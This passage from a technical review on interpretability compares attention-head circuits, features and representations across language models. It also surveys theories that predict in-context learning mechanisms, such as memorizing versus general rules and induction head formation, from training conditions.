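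Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

### Heads that look right and heads that matter

Researchers often look for a known type of head in a new model by its attention pattern. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether the heads found this way affect the answer in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with 64 smaller ones and uses eight of them per token.

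For indirect objects, Xu selected the five heads that most resembled name movers, those that attended much more to the right name than to the other at the end of the prompt. He selected S-inhibition heads similarly, by their attention to the repeated name, and took all the heads that attended very strongly to the previous token. He then replaced each group's output with its average. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the average change over ten draws when he ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

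| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Previous token heads | S-inhibition heads | Name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −33 (−4) | +7 (+3) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −32 (−7) | −17 (−10) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | +1 (−11) | −18 (−1) |

The type of head whose removal lowered accuracy most differed in each model, although removing OLMoE's previous token heads raised its accuracy by even more. Pythia's name movers had the expected attention pattern, yet removing them slightly improved its accuracy. They may still have contributed, since other heads could have compensated for their removal, and Tigges and colleagues had attributed most of the last step in Pythia models to name movers and copy suppression heads. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's output shifted to favor the wrong name.

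The disagreement between models also depends on the metric. Ablating S-inhibition heads left OLMoE's accuracy almost unchanged but cut its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore affected the choice between the two names in all three models. OLMoE's accuracy was low because it often ranked some other word above both names, even though it ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts.

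Xu measured an average baseline logit difference of 4.0 in Pythia 1B, while Venkatesh measured only 0.41 in the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B, so their prompts or scoring must differ in some important way. The low baseline also raises a question about Venkatesh's results, because a model with such a weak preference for the right name has little performance to lose.

Xu repeated the exercise on three other tasks:

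- **Later years.** The model completes a date range with a year after the first one.
- **Sequences.** It continues a series such as days of the week.
- **Variable binding.** It reads where two people live and then has to name one person's city.

Variable binding gave the clearest case of a misleading attention pattern. Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that attended most to the correct city, and ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was. When he excluded such heads and selected again, ablating the new selection lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected if those heads help. But the same exclusion failed in OLMo, where some of the heads that attend to the first token did contribute to the answer. Xu recommends ablating each selected head separately, because a group can include both heads that help and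 heads that hurt.

The random controls strengthen some of these results and weaken others. On the date task, ablating the five selected heads lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower it at all. On sequences, ablating the selected heads lowered OLMo's score by 81 points, but ablating random heads lowered it by 58 on average. All five selected heads were in the first layer, where ablating almost any group of heads does serious damage. This adds to the doubt about Venkatesh's first-layer result in Qwen.

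The ten-draw control does not cover the previous token heads, which had the largest effect in several comparisons, or any of the variable binding tests. The ablation that lowered Pythia's score on indirect objects by 82 points had no effect on the date task, which is some indirect evidence that ablating previous token heads does not simply break a model.

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with a similar effect, but his own results for variable binding are an exception. Previous token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points. He tested only one training run of each model, so he can't tell how much of the variation comes from the seed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), the companion paper that introduces the method, six copies of a 51-million-parameter model learned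 the same retrieval task with different heads.

Xu's claim that GPT-2 small can't do indirect object identification appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues' findings. The companion paper resolves this by listing its GPT-2 as a version trained on other text, not OpenAI's original model.

Induction, a simpler mechanism, transferred better. In every model Xu tested for the companion paper, a group of three to six heads was necessary for it. But the three models with a billion parameters had an accuracy of only 1% to 5% on the test sequences before ablation, so ablation could lower it only slightly.

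Xu makes two predictions that go well beyond the models he tested. Ablating previous token heads did the most damage in OLMoE on three of the four tasks, so he suggests that mixture-of-experts models build more complex circuits on top of these heads. He presents this as a hypothesis to test on other such models, since it rests on one network. He also suggests that if the differences between models persist above 70 billion parameters, researchers will have to search for circuits separately in models such as Llama, Claude and GPT-4. This is conjecture, because he tested no model near that size.

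### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

The studies so far found a circuit in each model and then compared the results. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. Their method, DFA for short, starts with a score for the importance of each attention head and MLP in the small model. It multiplies this list of scores, $s_S$, by a matrix $W$ to give a score for each component of the large model, then converts each score into a number between 0 and 1:

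$$m = \sigma(s_S W)$$

The number $m_j$ determines how much of component $j$'s normal activity to keep. If $A_j$ is the component's activation on the original prompt and $A'_j$ is its activation in the run on a corrupted prompt, the intervention replaces it with

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j + (1-m_j)A'_j$$

Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{intervened}}) + \lambda\,\bar{m}$$

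The first term measures how far the intervention changes the large model's predictions. The second is the average of $m$ multiplied by a constant, which prevents the method from keeping every component. Training therefore needs many runs of the large model, but it doesn't need a known circuit for that model.

Shao and colleagues judged a predicted circuit by its faithfulness at many sizes, from the few highest-scoring components up to the whole model. The area under that curve is the circuit performance ratio. A circuit that was perfectly faithful at every size would score 1, and an untrained random $W$ scored about 0.25. In the most demanding test they trained $W$ on all the tasks except one, then predicted the circuit for the remaining task. They compared this with direct attribution, which estimates the importance of components in the large model itself. These are averages over the tasks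 tested in each family:

| Models | Predicted from the small model | Direct attribution in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The controls suggest that $W$ captures some real correspondence in Llama. Scrambling the small model's scores or shuffling the columns of $W$ usually brought the result close to 0.25, as did matching layers by relative depth without any training. But on an easy set of school science questions, the result was still 0.40 with scrambled scores, versus 0.47 with the correct ones, so most of the gain on that task didn't depend on knowing which small-model components mattered.

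Predictions from Llama-3 1B were about as good for the 8B model as for the 3B model. Shao and colleagues describe transfer as best from 1B to 3B and weaker across larger gaps. This is true relative to direct attribution, mostly because direct attribution did badly on the 3B model. On addition and subtraction, direct attribution scored 0.26 and 0.25, no better than a random $W$, while the predicted circuits scored 0.51 and 0.49.

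In their Llama results, the average score for direct attribution rose with model size, from 0.31 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 3B model and 0.73 in the 8B model. These figures don't support their suggestion that attribution gives cleaner results in small models, which would explain how a prediction could beat it.

The predictions for Qwen barely beat a random $W$. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen may organise its components differently or that its importance scores may be noisier. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the result, because direct attribution worked well in the 1.5B model, at 0.82, yet scores from that model were of little use for predicting the 3B model's circuit.

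Two models may use the same mechanism even when a method transfers poorly between them. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the method scored 0.25 on indirect objects without training on that task, compared with 1.42 for direct attribution. Yet Merullo and colleagues had found all the main stages of the circuit in both models. A single matrix may be unable to represent the correspondence between the models, or five training tasks may be too few to learn it.

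Choosing the matrix is difficult because a more flexible version of the method can overfit its training tasks. When Shao and colleagues replaced $W$ with a small neural network, the average score from Llama-3 1B to 3B rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on training tasks but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out tasks.

The method also extrapolates less than its name suggests. Dehejia and colleagues held out a country and predicted its effect from the others. Shao and colleagues held out a task, but they had already run the large model on the remaining tasks to train $W$. Each new pair of models needs its own matrix, so the method can't predict a circuit in a model that doesn't exist yet, although it can save work on one that researchers already have.

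### Similar features and similar representations

Features seem to be more similar across architectures than circuits are. According to Rai and colleagues, Lan and colleagues (2024) and *Towards Universality* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare language models, and found highly similar features in models with different architectures, sizes and training. *Towards Universality* compared transformers with Mamba models, which have no attention heads. Mamba reads text in order and carries information forward in a fixed-size summary that it updates at each token. Most features were similar in the two kinds of model, and Mamba's induction circuits had a structure analogous to the transformer's, with some differences. A shared attention mechanism can't explain these similarities.

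The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when the models have different architectures or when one handles text and another images. The name refers to Plato's view that a deeper reality lies behind appearances.

One way to test the hypothesis is to compare which inputs each model treats as similar. For input $i$, let $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose representations lie closest to it in models A and B. The neighbourhood overlap across $n$ inputs is

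$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat", "wolf" and "puppy" in one model and "cat", "puppy" and "bone" in the other. The overlap for "dog" is two-thirds. This calculation works even if the two models' representations differ in size or orientation.

Huh and colleagues found that better-performing models had more similar representations. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that this trend appears only when similarity is measured by neighbourhood overlap.

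Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making models deeper or wider can also inflate their similarity scores. They correct for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing of inputs between the two models to estimate the score expected by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models that handle different kinds of data still had similar sets of close neighbours for each input, but not similar distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

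*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows up on this distinction by testing relations between inputs separately from distances, both locally and across the whole representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical worry that, without a better account of what makes an internal state represent something, a spurious correlation between two models could be mistaken for agreement about the world.

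Whether models converge also depends on which differences a measure ignores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the extreme case of a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation. If 1,000 activations are recorded in each of two models for each of 500 inputs, and each model's 500 vectors are linearly independent, some such transformation will turn one set exactly into the other. The models will therefore match perfectly whatever they have learned. If a measure instead required equal distances between activation vectors, models with different widths and tokenizers would almost never match. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

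### Why similar representations don't establish similar circuits

Two models with identical representations at some layer can still compute different functions. For example, two networks could both store the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, but one could output $x_1 + x_2$ and the other $x_1 - x_2$. A third network could compute the same sum from a different representation, by storing $2x_1$ and $x_2/2$ and giving them weights of ½ and 2. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this separation between representation and function in deep linear networks, where every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. In its simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution each had learned, not on whether they computed the same function.

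The clock and pizza algorithms can have the same representation and the same output but differ in the steps between, so a match on representation and output is not enough to show that two models use the same algorithm.

Similar representations can also come from the data. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* used centred kernel alignment to compare transformers with two older kinds of network that read text in order. It found moderate similarity across architectures even on tasks where all the models performed near chance. That similarity must reflect something other than a shared successful mechanism, such as the structure of the dataset or a common shortcut. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared Mamba and transformer circuits and found a similar gap between activations and function, with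 similarity scores of 0.78 for activations and 0.23 for function on the paper's own scales.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that, under a strict enough definition, similar representations imply functional similarity, meaning that the information needed for a task is equally available in both models. A circuit claim is instead about what a model does with that information. For example, both models might store the position of a repeated name, while only one uses it to choose the answer.

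*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions, the distance between two models' representations can be used in place of the distance between their circuits. The assumptions include a fixed relationship between circuits and the representations they produce. The theory also treats similarity as linear, which may not suit more complicated representations. Researchers could check the assumptions in particular cases by intervening on matching features in two models and comparing the effects. If changing a feature alters the answer in only one model, the two models use that feature differently, even if they represent it similarly.

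## Predicting a network's mechanism from its training conditions

The studies so far looked for mechanisms in already trained networks. A theory that predicted a network's mechanism from its data, architecture and training time would also apply to networks that don't exist yet. It would be the nearest counterpart to economists' structural models, which predict choices under conditions nobody has observed. The best-developed theories of this kind concern in-context learning in small transformers. They predict behaviour well but reveal less about the circuits that produce it.

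### Memorizing tasks or learning a general rule

Suppose a network trains on sequences of coloured balls, with each sequence drawn from one of two urns. One urn is 90% red and the other is 10% red. The network then sees ten balls, seven of them red, and has to predict the next. If it has memorized the urns, it can infer that the sequence almost certainly came from the first one and give red a probability of 90%. Or it can count the balls of each colour and add one to each count, a general rule that gives red a probability of 8/12, or 67%. Memorizing works better for the two training urns, but the general rule also works for new ones.

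Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied how this choice depends on the number of training tasks. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights that turned eight input numbers into one output, with some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and predicted each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew the training tasks from a fixed set and varied its size.

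The researchers compared the network with two ideal methods. The memorizing method averages the weights of the training tasks, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples. The general method, ridge regression, estimates new weights from the examples and favours small values. It is the best possible method for the full range of tasks from which they drew the training set.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more examples of the same tasks. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The extra data made the network more like the memorizing method below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss there.

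The threshold varies with the network and its training conditions, so researchers cannot apply one value to other networks. In a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled when tasks had 16 weights instead of eight, and doubled again with 32. Weight decay lowered it.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why networks switch between the two methods. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex because the network has to store every task. The theory assumes that networks start out biased toward simple methods, and that evidence from training gradually outweighs this bias.

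Write $N$ for the number of training updates and $D$ for the number of tasks. The balance of evidence in favour of memorizing is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorizing lowers the loss on training tasks, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and general methods. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed a program for each method, together with any data it needs, and took the smallest file size. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two methods' outputs, $M$ and $G$:

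$$\sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G$$

The function $\sigma$ converts $\eta$ into a weight between 0 and 1. For the two urns, take invented values of 0.5 for $\alpha$, 0.02 for $\gamma\Delta L$ and 4 for the whole complexity term:

| Training updates | Loss term | Complexity term | Weight on memorizing | Predicted chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 69% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 78% |
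| 90,000 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 87% |

The network follows the general rule early in training and later abandons it. If additional tasks doubled the complexity term and left $\Delta L$ unchanged, the halfway point would move from 40,000 updates to 160,000.

The theory has three constants to fit. $\alpha$ sets how quickly the returns from further training diminish, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily the loss counts. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed any one of them, the predictions got worse.

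They tested the theory on urns, on regression tasks like those above, and on a classification task. In the classification task, the network must label an item that also appears earlier in the prompt, so it can either recall the label from training or copy it from the prompt. For each combination of settings, such as prompt length and network width, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and held out the other 20%.

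Across 72 such grids, the predictions matched the networks' outputs closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, rank correlation of 0.97 for urns, and agreement of 0.92 for classification. The theory also performed well on held-out conditions, but these lay on the same grid as the fitted ones, so they tested only small changes to settings already studied. The test also left out the start of training, before a mixture of the two methods could describe the network.

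A harder test was to predict when networks trained on more tasks would switch to memorizing. The theory implies that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and it did in runs of up to 10 million updates. At the two largest numbers of tasks, however, the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted.

The theory describes only a network's inputs and outputs. The urn networks had one layer and never learned induction heads, but they switched methods in the same way as networks in other studies whose general rule relied on these heads. The theory can therefore describe networks with different circuits, so it applies widely but can't identify which circuit a network uses. It also couldn't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm if both gave the same answers.

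### Deriving the switch from the data

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, tried to predict the switch without fitting any constants to trained networks. They studied the urn task but called the urns topics and the sequences documents. With $D$ topics, a vocabulary of $K$ words and documents of $T$ words, memorizing requires the network to learn about $DK$ numbers. A training set of $N$ documents contains $NT$ words, so the network should start to memorize the topics when

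$$N \approx \frac{DK}{T}$$

With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, this is about 128 documents, rising to about 256 with 1,024 topics. To learn the general rule, a network must learn roughly $K^2$ numbers, regardless of the number of topics. With enough topics, the general rule should therefore appear first and persist until the network has enough data to memorize the topics.

Small transformers followed both predictions. But Cagnetta and Christensen searched extensively for the best network size, learning rate, batch size and training time, so their result describes a well-tuned network. It doesn't predict how many updates a particular training procedure will need, which Wurgaft and colleagues modelled.

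*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found a similar contrast in a simplified model whose training the paper describes with equations. With 10 training tasks, the test loss rose as the model memorized them, while with 100 tasks it fell throughout training.

### Skills learned in order of use

These theories cover two methods for one task. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of everything a language model learns. It suggests that knowledge consists of separate units called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. If all quanta help equally each time the model uses them, the most useful are the ones it uses most often.

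The theory assumes that the $k$-th most common quantum is useful with probability

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though each quantum appears suddenly. With $\alpha$ at 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured in Pythia models, learning ten times as many quanta would remove only about 17% of the remaining avoidable loss.

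The theory predicts that if a small model has room for 100 quanta and a large one has room for 1,000, the large model will have the same 100 plus the next 900. A mechanism found in the small model should therefore reappear in the large one, and mechanisms found only in the large model should handle rarer situations. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that smaller models lacked Chinchilla's ability to match answers to letters because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, which fits this prediction.

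Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common. The order was noisier when the researchers varied network size instead of the amount of data, possibly because the initial parameters also affected which subtasks a network learned.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. If each group represents a quantum, the group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit many other theories. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes. This could mean that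 each token depends on many quanta, or that learning is gradual and quanta don't exist.

This analysis grouped tokens in only one model, so it did not test whether a larger model uses the same mechanisms. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might completely change what networks learn. Tigges and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit used duplicate token heads in larger Pythia models but not in the 160M model, which suggests that some details do change. The order in which models learn skills may therefore predict which skills two models share better than it predicts which circuits they share.

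### Which quantities stay fixed

A structural model is useful in new conditions only if some of its quantities stay the same. In Wurgaft and colleagues' theory, the form of the equation was the same for all three tasks, but the constants depended on the task and the network. $\beta$ fell exponentially as the networks' MLPs became wider, so wider networks memorized more readily. Anyone who fitted the constants to a narrow network would overestimate how long a wide one would keep using the general rule. The decline in $\beta$ was regular enough that researchers might be able to predict it for a new width, which would be a better test than holding out points on the same grid.

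The measure of complexity did not transfer without adjustment either. In three of the classification conditions, the code for both methods compressed to similar sizes, although memorizing a few items was evidently easier for the transformers than copying from the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the size of the general method's code by five. The predictions then fit well, but nobody could have known in advance that the correction was necessary.

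Changes to the training procedure can also affect the outcome. In one regression experiment, networks followed the predicted path to memorizing when the learning rate rose to its full value over 500 updates, but not when the increase took 5,000. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found one change to training that made networks memorize sooner without affecting the general solution, and another that delayed the general solution without affecting memorizing. These results support the idea that the two solutions compete, but also show that the data alone don't determine which is ahead at a given time.

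The quantization model treats the order of the quanta as fixed for a given dataset. The order would change with the data, but researchers could predict the new order if they could measure how often each skill is useful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps.

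### From toy tasks to natural text

Researchers have tested these theories mainly on tasks built to suit them. Wurgaft and colleagues could write down the memorizing and general methods exactly and count the training tasks, but nobody can do either for a large collection of text. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks or measure their diversity.

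Defenders can reply that the theories make falsifiable predictions. Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' theory implies that the network should still drift towards memorizing. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, the general behaviour lasted for all 100,000 updates, but the networks approached the memorizing method faster than they approached ridge regression, which supports the predicted drift. However, Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for 2 million updates without seeing the threshold move, so the claim that such networks will eventually memorize is still an extrapolation.

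This is a good reason to take the theories seriously as accounts of small transformers, but only tests on natural text can show whether they apply to language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, ran a test of this kind for a simpler question, which was when induction heads start to form. Their formula uses only the number of text sequences per update, $B$, and the number of tokens in each sequence, $C$:

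$$\text{tokens before induction heads form} = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it gives about 407 million, although the model needs fewer updates to reach that total. The relationship did not change significantly with model size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Results were also similar across three seeds for the six configurations that the researchers repeated.

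The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's success, because the observed number is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, so some correlation is built in. The formula may also fail under other conditions. Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing, and earlier research on an artificial recall task found that longer sequences delayed induction heads instead of bringing them forward.

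They also predicted whether induction heads would form at all. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, varying how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared. This fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that a model formed far fewer strong induction heads when training gave it little reward for copying.

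Of the theories here, this one comes closest to predicting a mechanism in a real language model from its training conditions. But it predicts only when one type of head will form, not how much a model will rely on that head once others, such as function-vector heads, have developed.
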